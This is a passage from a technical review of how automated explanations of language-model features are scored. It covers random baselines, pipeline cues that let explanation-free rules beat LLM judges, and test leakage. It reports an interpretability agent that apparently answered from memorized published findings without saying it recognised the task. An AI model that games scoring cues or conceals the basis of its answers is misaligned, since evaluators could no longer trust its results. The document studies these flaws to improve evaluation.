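| The network's weights | Real text, with each word entering the network in the same form every time | The score doesn't require anything the network learned |
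| The numbers that stand for the words | A trained network | The judge can score well with no pattern to describe |
| The dictionary | A trained network reading real text | The score doesn't require SAE training |
| The explanation | Everything else | The score doesn't depend on the explanation |

### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the weights and the input of Pythia, a family of open language models. They used five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and compared five versions of each:

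- The trained version is the ordinary model.
- One re-randomised version has random numbers for all its weights, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix.
- Another re-randomised version keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and has random weights everywhere else.
- The step-0 version is the actual model as it stood before training began.
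- The noise control is the trained model, but every token enters as a fresh list of random numbers, so that "June" looks different each time it occurs.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on layers throughout each network. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its layer had activations, with 32 features active at a time. They drew 100 features from each SAE. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the explanations and judged them by fuzzing. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

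In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The results were similar with detection, and also when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the smaller models.

Their appendix lists 16 randomly sampled features for each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The averages of the listed values are:

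| Version | Fuzzing AUC | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Each row covers 16 features, so differences of a few hundredths in the AUC are noise. The differences in the last column are much larger.

### Features that fire on one word

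Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Let $p_v$ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, in the strongly activating passages that the explainer sees. Up to a scaling factor, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

A feature's entropy is zero if it fires on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. For example, a deadline feature that fires on "30", "June", "Friday" and "midnight" has a higher entropy than a feature that fires only on "vegetables".

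Heap and colleagues found that entropy rises from the early layers to the late ones in trained networks but stays low throughout random networks. None of the 48 listed features from random versions of the largest model has an entropy above 0.37, while nine of the 16 from the trained version are above 0.4.

The likely reason is that every "June" enters a random network as the same list of numbers, even though nothing in the network distinguishes a June deadline from a June birthday. Later layers add to this list instead of replacing it, so a dictionary trained on a late layer can still pick out the word. The noise control breaks the link between a word and its list, so its features fire on scattered tokens. The explainer then gives descriptions such as "function words and punctuation", which don't help the judge.

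Single-word features are easy to describe because the explainer sees the same word marked in every example. They are also easy to score. In fuzzing, the judge only has to check whether the marked word is the one in the explanation. In detection, the word seldom appears in random passages where the feature is silent, unless it is a common one. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

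In random networks, Heap and colleagues found that the features with the lowest entropy tended to score highest. The relation was weaker in trained networks, where some features combined high entropy with a high score. One of the listed features fires on the numbers in street addresses, which involves many different tokens, and scores 0.96. (Its explanation, roughly "numbers used as identifiers in formal documents", is broader than the addresses in its examples, so the problem of broad explanations turns up here too.)

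The listed features also suggest that scores favour single words over more complex patterns. In the last two layers sampled, the four features from the trained network average 0.71, and the twelve from random networks average 0.91. Four features are too few to determine the size of this gap. But if the gap is real, it affects comparisons between dictionaries, because a designer could raise a dictionary's average score by replacing features that depend on context with features that each fire on one word.

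A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also pointed out that the features sampled from random networks were all single-token features. The commenter said that several interpretability researchers considered the result valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network as it was and randomised parts of the dictionary. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature contributes to the copy of the activations. They built three baselines:

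- In the frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder directions are random and stay fixed while the encoder trains.
- In the soft-frozen baseline, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The encoder trains freely.
- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder directions are random and stay fixed. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder train.

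The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 features from each dictionary and had GPT-4o-mini write an explanation of each from up to 15 of the passages where it fired most strongly. In a separate call, GPT-4o-mini judged 50 firing and 50 random silent passages per feature. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one (0.88 in one place in the paper). These scores come from a single run.

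The near-tie is less surprising than it looks, because the soft-frozen dictionary isn't very random. An explanation's score depends only on when the feature fires. That is the encoder's job, and here the encoder trained without restriction. Even the decoder had room to learn. Let $w$ be a random starting direction and $f$ a useful direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions the two are almost certainly close to a right angle. If the angle is exactly right, the direction

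$$d = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$$

has length 1 and a similarity of 0.8 with $w$, so the rule allows it. Its similarity with $f$ is 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given true feature. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a good deal of learning below that mark.

The frozen encoder is a better null model for explanation scores, since the contexts in which its features fire depend on random directions. About 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Most of the random firing patterns therefore scored badly, and the judge distinguished them from those of the trained dictionary. The high scores for the 30 percent may not be mistakes, because the underlying network is trained, and passages that lie far out along a random direction in its activations may have something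 in common. One description that Korznikov and colleagues quote from their baselines is "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

Paulo and colleagues used a dictionary with no training at all. Its median score was 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained dictionary. Explanations assigned at random had a median of 0.51 on both tasks. A "random dictionary" can therefore score anywhere from near chance to nearly as high as a trained one. Much of this variation probably comes from how much of the dictionary is still trained, though the two groups also used different networks and judges.

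Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active in each sample and some far more common than others. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 features. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of their variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

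Rarity was only part of the problem. When every known feature was equally common, one design found just 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. TopK's advantage didn't carry over to the real network, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

The artificial test used no explainer or judge, so it can't show that explanation scores are wrong. But it does give a reason for caution about the dictionaries, because an SAE can reconstruct a network's activations well and still miss most of the components that make them up. An explanation of an SAE feature could then be accurate about when the feature fires, even though the feature corresponds to nothing the network represents separately.

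### Where trained networks scored higher

Random networks don't always do as well as trained ones. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained one dictionary on a one-layer transformer language model and another on a copy with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which scores effectively distinguished the trained network from the shuffled one. The shuffled copy also had many single-word features, but the Anthropic researchers could make little sense of its other features.

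Heap and colleagues found a similar gap in their smallest models. The random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suggest that bigger dictionaries have more specific features, which make the judge's task easier, but their own results don't clearly support this. On the one-billion-parameter model, they trained SAEs with one thirty-second as many features, only four of them active at a time. These SAEs reproduced the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores.

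The cause of the gap is therefore unsettled. The result is a practical problem because researchers most need automated scores for large models, where the scores were worst at distinguishing trained networks from random ones.

### Whether the explanations are true

The main reply to these results is that random networks preserve real structure in text. If a feature of a random network fires on "vegetables", an explanation that describes this is true and deserves its high score.

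Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and give a short argument for it. Suppose that the input $x$ is a sum of a few signals out of many. Write $z$ for the list of signals, most of them zero, $D$ for the matrix of their directions and $\varepsilon$ for a little noise. A layer that multiplies the input by any matrix $W$, random or not, then gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

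The same few signals are still there, only in different directions, so an SAE may be able to find them as before.

Real networks also contain steps that aren't matrix multiplications. To test their effect, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small, random two-layer network. SAEs could reconstruct its output with few active features almost as easily when the input was plain noise as when it had sparse structure. Random networks may therefore create some apparent sparsity as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more. Created sparsity isn't enough for a high explanation score, though, because the judge is given only text. The feature also has to follow the text in a way an explanation can describe.

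Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They point out that a rare concept in language often has its own word, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or correspond to any one symbol. If that is right, random language models score well because words already mark many concepts.

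The listed features allow a rough check of whether the explanations are true. Of the 48 from random versions of the largest model, 23 score above 0.9. Many of their explanations are plainly right. One names the word "vegetables" and scores 0.96, and another names the ampersand and scores 1.00. But at least five of the 23 have explanations that fit none of the passages listed with them:

| What the feature fires on in the listed passages | Explanation, shortened | Score |
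|---|---|---|
| "cou", as in "couple" and French "parcourez" | Polite expressions of gratitude | 0.95 |
| "thel", as in "Ethel" | A place or group where people gather | 0.94 |
| "unted", as in "undaunted" | The token "ol" | 0.93 |
| "Sant", as in "Santorini" | Past-tense verb forms | 0.92 |
| "times", as in "frame-times" | The tokens "rise" and "lock" | 0.91 |

These explanations may be better than they look. Features of random networks sometimes fire on two or three unrelated fragments, and the explainer may have described one that the listed passages don't include. The judge may also have found the answers without the explanation. Heap and colleagues based their pipeline on that of Paulo and colleagues, in which the judge sees five items at once. The same odd fragment marked in several of them could reveal the answers.

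A sixth case is easier to interpret. The feature fires on "hand", and its explanation is about body parts and objects held in the hand. Three of the five listed passages use the phrase "on the other hand", which doesn't fit that explanation, yet the explanation scores 0.92. The judge probably accepted the marked word "hand" whatever it meant. If so, the explainer's error about the feature and the judge's matching error about the explanation cancelled out.

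Trained networks have such cases too. One early-layer feature is explained as responding to words that start with "Re" and suggest repetition or return. This explanation scores 0.96, although the listed passages are about names such as Kreikas and Kreber. So the reply is right about many explanations from random networks, but a high score doesn't show that any particular explanation is true.

### The judge or the inference

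These experiments cast more doubt on a conclusion that people draw from the judge's scores than on the judge itself. Scores fall to about chance when noise replaces the words or when explanations are assigned at random, so the judge doesn't give high scores regardless of what it reads. It does seem to accept some false explanations, as with "hand", but the random networks would probably score well even with a perfect judge, because a true description of a single-word feature is easy to write and apply.

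A high score does not show that the network has learned something. The score compares the judge's answers with the feature's firings, and it does not depend on why the feature fires. A feature for "vegetables" can exist because training produced it or because the word enters the network in the same form every time, and the score is the same in both cases. Tests that change a feature's value and observe the network's output address a separate question, whether the network uses the feature at all.

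A comparison with random baselines can support the claim better than a score alone. Heap and colleagues recommend using such baselines routinely, and Korznikov and colleagues advise training their three baselines alongside any new SAE design and checking the gap on each measure separately. An average gap could still mislead if the trained network has fewer single-word features, since its more complex features are harder to score. It would be fairer to compare features of similar entropy, or to look for features with both high entropy and a high score, which Heap and colleagues found only in trained networks.

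However, entropy is only a rough guide to complexity. The noise control has the highest average entropy in the table, even though its features are meaningless. A feature that fires on "June" in deadlines but never in birthdays has an entropy of zero, as does one that fires on every "June", but only the first requires the network to have learned something about context. A test with random silent passages would hardly distinguish the two.

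## Scoring test items without reading the explanation

A random network still gives the judge real text and an explanation to apply to it. As a more extreme control, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for explanation-free rules, which use neither the explanation nor the words of the passage. These rules answer test items only from how a pipeline built them: where a passage starts and stops, which tokens are marked and which passages come first. If such a rule scores as well as a judge, the judge's score alone can't be evidence that the explanation is good.

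The idea comes from tests of natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences, but *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple word-based classifier did well with only the second one. It could do so because the people who wrote the test chose words that hinted at the answer. For example, someone contradicted a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them, and "not" suggests a contradiction.

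Programs build the test items for feature explanations, and they can leave far more regular traces in the items than people would. Chen examined data from Neuronpedia, SAEBench, OpenAI's 2023 release and EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi. All but SAEBench had a cue that a rule could use to score items without reading the explanation.

### The peak in the middle

The largest set consists of 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. All but one used Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. A typical run has 20 passages on which the feature fires and five on which it does not, each 17 tokens long. The software cut the firing passages around the strongest activation, so in 91.3 percent of them that activation is on the ninth token, in the middle of the passage.

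The marks in a firing passage go on strongly activating tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. A random number generator places the marks in a silent passage, and by Chen's reconstruction it almost never chose the ninth. Classifying a passage as firing whenever its ninth token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the judges averaged 0.838 on the same items. This rule scored higher than Gemini on 312 runs and lower on 59, and higher than Llama on 437 runs and lower on 23.

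Centred passages would also make simulation easy. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. To see why the correlation is high, suppose a feature fires with equal strength on the middle (ninth) token of 20 passages and doesn't fire at all in five others. The rule is then wrong only about the middle tokens of those five passages, and its correlation is 0.89.

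SAEBench also centres its windows, but it doesn't mark any tokens for the judge. Every window has a middle token, so a rule based on position can't separate windows where the feature fires from those where it doesn't.

### The number and place of the marks

The stored runs include each passage's text, activations and verdict, but not its marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the code that Neuronpedia's server runs, a modified copy of delphi's predecessor, but had to infer the version. If the inferred version is wrong, the marks in silent passages could be in other places. If those marks were placed uniformly at random, the centre rule would average 0.880, still above the judges' 0.838, but it would score higher than the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is compatible with chance.

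Counting the marks avoids this weakness. In a firing passage, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the passage's maximum. For a silent passage, it takes the average number of tokens with any activation in the firing passages, rounds it up and marks that many. Suppose the deadline feature always fires strongly on "30" and "June" and faintly on "arrive" and "by". Firing passages would then have two marks and silent ones four. In the GPT-2 runs, firing passages averaged 1.9 marks and silent ones 3.6. All the silent passages in a run have the same number of marks, so the rule is to answer yes for any passage with a different number. The page for Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* score describes random marks in "the same proportion" as in firing passages, which does not match the rebuilt marks.

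Delphi's test items can also be scored without reading the explanation, but in a different way. By default, Delphi no longer centres its 32-token passages, but it always marks position 24 (counting from zero) in the silent ones. Only 4.3 percent of firing passages have a mark there, so a rule can classify any passage with that mark as silent. With centring switched on, the peaks of firing passages also fall on position 24, and this rule does no better than chance. A second fixed mark, at position 31, then distinguishes silent passages from firing ones.

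| Fuzzing items | Best position rule | Mark-count rule | Stored judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 (1,001 runs) | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma (27 runs) | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, default | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |
| Delphi, centred | 0.994 | 0.935 | – |

In the newer Gemma runs, the peak can be anywhere in the 127-token passage, so the centre rule hardly works. These runs cover only 12 features. Chen chose the rule for centred delphi passages after seeing the data, so its figure of 0.994 is somewhat optimistic.

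### The strongest excerpts first

OpenAI's simulation data mix a neuron's top-activating excerpts with random ones. For all 400 neurons Chen sampled, the files list the five top excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none in the rest has an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, which used the explanation. The rule scored higher on 287 of the 400 neurons. Chen thought of this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-4 got its score.

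The rule works because the score pools all the tokens before computing the correlation. Knowing which excerpts are active earns credit even if the prediction is useless within each excerpt. Chen separates the two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A rule that gives every token in an excerpt the same value has no within-excerpt variance, so it can score at most $\sqrt{B}$.

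That ceiling depends on how many tokens the neuron fires on in each excerpt. With five top excerpts and five silent ones, each 64 tokens long, the order rule scores 0.29 if the neuron fires equally on ten tokens in each top excerpt, and 0.09 if it fires on only one. The average ceiling for the 400 neurons was 0.288, so even a perfect excerpt-level guess would be a poor simulation by most standards, though it would still beat GPT-4's average.

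Chen ran Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, on the same neurons and explanations. Jev averaged 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Under the same split, about 0.027 of that lead came from the between-excerpt part. The lead disappeared when Chen compared ranks instead of values.

### Test examples the explainer has seen

While replicating delphi's sampling, Chen found that 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had already been given to the explainer. This leak occurs because the software resets its random number generator to the same starting point before drawing the explainer's examples and again before drawing the test examples.

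Suppose an explanation fits all 10 test examples that the explainer saw but only half of the other 40. It would fit 30 of the 50, or 60 percent, even though it fits only 50 percent of new passages. Chen did not measure how much this affects real scores.

### Whether judges use the cues

The data contain a shortcut, but the judges' scores are a first sign that they didn't use it, since a judge that relied on the middle token would have scored about 0.98.

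Chen also looked at the items on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Among the first 50 features, there were 11 firing passages with no mark in the middle and five silent passages with a mark there. Three language model judges accepted nine or ten of the 11 and rejected all five, so none of them agreed with the rule on more than two of the 16 items. This is a very small sample, but these are the items on which a judge's reliance on the cue would show.

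It is harder to rule out that judges used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where the count rule was more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this may be because features that fire sharply are easier for both the judges and the rule.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) makes a similar distinction for exams that models can pass by seeing only the answer choices. Some models succeed by inferring the missing question, which takes real ability. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the exam or the model is at fault.

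A model trained on such items is more likely to learn the shortcut. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's stored passages to predict, given the explanation, which tokens a feature fires on. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same encoder trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83 percent of the original score. When the encoder trained with explanations was tested on passages without the position cue, its score fell to 0.193. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports the same pattern in exam benchmarks, where small models trained on only the answer choices did well on unseen questions.

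### Whether the cues change the ranking

If a cue raised all scores equally, comparisons between features, explanations or dictionaries could still be valid. Chen therefore specified a test in advance. For 49 features, the test compared Jev's simulation scores on the stored passages with the centre rule's scores and with Jev's scores on ordinary text without the position cue. The cue would count as harmful if the stored-passage scores followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed Jev's scores on ordinary text.

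The rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule and 0.73 with the scores on ordinary text. The position of the peak seems to affect the scores, but the test gave no evidence that it changes the features' ranking.

The test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the cue with the cue-free scores, and it detected the cue only once the cue's weight reached about 0.6. It also covers only one judge and one SAE. A related test checked whether the cue changes which of several explanations for a feature scores best. The best-scoring explanation differed between the stored and the ordinary passages for about 29 percent of features, but it differed about as often between two halves of the same data, so ten passages per feature were too few to tell whether the cue had an effect.

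Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on ordinary text, with lower scores on ordinary text for 44 of the 49 features. The two sets also differ in passage length and in their share of silent passages, so the cue may not account for the whole drop. Even so, a pipeline that scores 0.48 does not necessarily have better explanations than one that scores 0.33.

### Removing the cues

The position cue is the easiest to remove. Chen cut 64-token passages from web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, using five firing passages and five random ones for most features. The centre rule then scored 0.003, and guessing the best single position out of 64 scored 0.015. An earlier attempt joined four stored passages into one, but this only moved the peaks to four new places. A rule based on those places scored 0.496, while Jev scored 0.476.

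Activations have to be computed for new passages, and it is easy to get them wrong. When Chen left out the marker that opens a text, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included. Without the marker, the first real word takes its place and receives a very large activation.

For the marks, the remedy is to make them look the same in both kinds of passage. Suppose a rule that reads only the marks says yes to a share $q$ of the firing passages. If every pattern of marks is equally common among the silent passages, the rule must say yes to the same share $q$ of those. It is then right on $q$ of the firing passages and $1-q$ of the silent ones:

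$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\,[\,q + (1-q)\,] = \tfrac12$$

A pipeline could do this by giving each silent passage the mark positions of a randomly chosen firing passage of the same length. Chen derived this method but has not built or scored any test items with it.

The proof covers only rules that ignore the text. Copied marks would fall on arbitrary words, while genuine marks would keep falling on the few words that make the feature fire. A judge that sees several passages at once might notice the repeated words and answer correctly without using the explanation.

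### The shuffled-explanation control

Another way to test whether a judge uses the explanation is to give it the wrong one. In the shuffled-explanation control, each feature gets an explanation written for a different feature, and everything else stays the same. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used such random pairings as a baseline, and *CoSy* (2024) compared true explanations of image neurons with randomly selected ones.

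Jev and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, clearly used the explanations. On Chen's natural passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while Llama scored 0.194 and 0.019. Most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within a passage, which no position rule could do there. In detection on Neuronpedia's stored passages, which involves no marks, Jev's balanced accuracy similarly fell from 0.803 to 0.504 when the explanations were shuffled. But two small open models of the same type as Jev did not use the explanations, scoring about zero on OpenAI's neurons with or without the right one.

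Shuffling the explanations can make a test seem to depend on them more than it does, because a wrong explanation misleads the judge. Chen's trained encoder kept only 31 percent of its score when the explanations were shuffled, although the version trained without explanations reached 83 percent. The shuffled control shows that the judge responds to the explanation, but not how much of the score the judge could get without one.

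Chen therefore recommends publishing the best explanation-free rule beside every score, and treats a score as evidence only if it beats that rule and falls to the rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled. A judge that ignores the marks' positions could fail this strict standard on the GPT-2 items, where the rule scores 0.979, even if the explanations were informative. Passing would not show that an explanation is precise, since an explanation that is ten times too broad will also beat one about an unrelated feature.

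### Agents that may know the answer

Similar problems arise when language models do more of the research themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that experiments on the parts of a circuit, a group of network components that jointly perform a task. They gave it six circuits that researchers had already analysed. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones, and the agent appeared competitive with the experts.

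But the published findings were on the internet. When the researchers asked Claude about one well-known circuit, it listed the components and their roles from memory, though it had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. For another circuit, it said it didn't know the findings but guessed a broadly similar mechanism from a single example. Because there are so few plausible mechanisms, an agent can do well without learning anything from its experiments.

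To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results of its experiments with scrambled versions of the same results. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed 70 percent, then fell substantially. Memory alone would not have produced that fall. At lower shares, the agent could have been relying on memory or still finding a pattern despite the scrambling.

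The published answers also had faults. One component was generally described as attending to the previous word, but in a sample of 150 texts it attended most strongly to that word only 42 percent of the time. An agent that described it more accurately would lose points. Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. It assumes that if two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. The experts' groupings scored higher than random ones on all five circuits where they tried it.

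### Describing activations without seeing them

Some newer methods skip features and have a language model describe a network's activations directly. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual tests of these methods require the activations. For example, one model reads a text about a country, and a second model receives the first one's activations and has to name the country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave the second model the text instead of the activations.

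With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the text-only baseline was right 64 percent of the time. Of the two activation-reading methods, Latent Interpretation Tuning also got 64 percent and Patchscopes got 38. With a Ministral model, the baseline got 68 percent, Latent Interpretation Tuning 61 and Patchscopes 27. The activations may have contributed only a copy of the text. Li and colleagues found support for this when they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, because answers based on the reconstruction were about as good on most of the tasks.

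They then built a test that can't be answered from the text. They taught the first model facts about invented people, then gave the second model the first model's activations and asked it about those people. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact. After the second model had also learned such facts, Latent Interpretation Tuning averaged 24 percent. It averaged 27 percent when only the second model had learned them, even though the first model then contained no information about them.

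Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to remove this shortcut. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. They used these questions for training and released a separate benchmark meant to resist the same shortcut. There is some evidence that activations can provide information the text doesn't. When asked to explain why a model was about to reverse its reasoning, an existing activation reader averaged 2.10 out of 5 using the activations of the last 50 tokens. The model itself scored lower using the full text. With only the final token's activations, the reader averaged 1.26.

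## Tests on features whose correct explanation is known

A judge's score can depend on the explanation and still be higher for a wrong explanation than for the right one. Nobody can check this for most features, because the right explanation is unknown. The exceptions are a few kinds of unit that people built or trained for a particular job, so they know the right explanation at least roughly. A sound score should rank the intended explanation of such a unit above all others.

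The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each category, so the "flamingo" neuron should activate strongly on pictures of flamingos. In a language model, each final-layer neuron stands for one possible next token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations trained to detect a labelled concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A synthetic feature follows a rule that the researcher wrote.

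### Ranking right explanations above wrong ones

In a second experiment, alongside their missing-labels and extra-labels tests, Oikarinen and colleagues compared scoring formulas on final-layer neurons, probes and similar units. They listed candidate concepts, including the intended one for each unit, and scored every unit against every concept. With 1,000 category neurons and 1,000 categories, this gives a million pairs, of which 1,000 are right. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each formula separated right pairs from wrong ones. The area is 1 if every right pair scores above every wrong pair, and about 0.001 for guessing. The labels came from the datasets or, in some settings, from an image model, and no language model judge was used.

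Averaged over ten settings, ordinary correlation came first with 0.88, while correlation with top-and-random sampling got 0.66. Some of the individual settings are more informative than the averages:

| Formula | 1,000 image categories | With 400 broader categories added | 1,000 categories, labels from a model | GPT-2 small, 500 tokens | Average of all ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
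| F1-score | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

With 1,000 separate categories and correct labels, every formula in the table scores almost perfectly, including recall. The categories don't overlap, so no wrong candidate is a broader version of the right one. Adding broader categories to the list lowers recall's score to 0.08, because "bird" covers the flamingo neuron's firings as completely as "flamingo" does. A test with known answers therefore reveals a bias towards broad explanations only if some of the wrong answers are broad. Balanced accuracy did very well in the GPT-2 setting, where the wrong answers were other single tokens.

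The comparison between the two versions of correlation is slightly uneven, because the top-and-random version used 50 inputs per unit and the ordinary version used the whole dataset (204,800 tokens for GPT-2). The small sample probably accounts for part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.66. It would explain the low figure for GPT-2, where breadth can hardly be the cause. Fifty inputs drawn uniformly might do even worse, since a rare feature would seldom fire on any of them.

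### Swapping high and middle activations

Yes-or-no scoring treats weak and strong firings alike. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang measured what this misses. They generated 80 synthetic features, each with a rule that sets its activation to high, middling or zero depending on the scene. For each feature they wrote a correct explanation and a reversed one, which gave the same conditions for firing but swapped the high and middling cases. A made-up pair is "requests, most strongly those with a deadline" and "requests, most strongly those without a deadline".

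Several scoring methods then received the same explanations and the same 18 sets of three passages per feature. Zhang and Wang counted the features for which the correct explanation got the higher score:

- Their own method, in which the judge ranks three passages by activation, succeeded on all 80.
- Discretised magnitude, in which the judge predicts the activation on a scale of fixed steps, succeeded on 67.
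- The yes-or-no methods, including an adaptation of fuzzing, succeeded on 22 at most.

The last result largely follows from the test's design, because both explanations imply the same yes-or-no answers and a perfect judge would score them equally. But some yes-or-no methods did worse. Zhang and Wang also calculated success rates that count a tie as half, so a tie on every feature would give 0.5. Their reported differences imply rates of 0.58 for plain detection, 0.31 for another yes-or-no task and 0.24 for the fuzzing adaptation. A rate below 0.5 means the reversed explanation scored higher more often than the correct one. Perhaps the judge said no to middling passages when the correct explanation described them as weaker, but still said yes to the strongest passages when the reversed explanation described those as weaker.

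### The ranking method step by step

Zhang and Wang call their method Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). A monosemantic feature is one that responds to a single coherent concept. A feature's dominance is its average share of all feature activity. If $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $x$, its share there is

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

For each SAE, the procedure is as follows:

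1. A program runs text through the model, typically 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens, and averages each feature's share over all tokens.
2. It drops features that fire in fewer than 80 sequences, sorts the rest by dominance, divides them into quarters and draws 20 features from each quarter.
3. For each of these 80 features, it sorts the sequences by their highest activation. The explainer receives the top 20, with the strongest token of each but no activation values, and has to describe the pattern in one sentence of at most 15 words.
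4. The program splits the remaining sequences into an upper and a lower half. The 20 strongest in the upper half form the high group, the next 20 the middle group, and the 20 weakest in the lower half the low group.
5. The judge answers 20 questions. Each contains one passage from each group, with its strongest token highlighted, and the judge ranks the three by activation.
6. The score is the share of questions in which the whole order is right. Guessing would give one in six, or 17 percent.

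Every feature gets the same mix of activation strengths, so assuming that a feature is rare or common does not help a judge. Ranking also preserves differences that a fixed scale can hide. If a feature reaches 100 once but otherwise stays between 2 and 8, a scale of ten equal steps puts all its ordinary activations in the lowest step.

The method needs more information than most explanations give. For example, "Dates that set a deadline" doesn't specify activation strength, so the judge has to assume that the clearest deadline produces the highest activation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives this assumption some support. It used an intruder test, in which a judge picks the passage that doesn't belong with the others. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 0.75 even with passages from the lower tenths of the activation range. Weak activations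 therefore often fit a recognisable pattern, but a short explanation may still not predict their order.

Ranking also does little to detect explanations that are too broad. The program collects passages on which the feature fires, so the low group should mostly contain weak firings, although the paper allows for some passages on which the feature is silent. An explanation such as "dates" would rarely be tested on a birthday.

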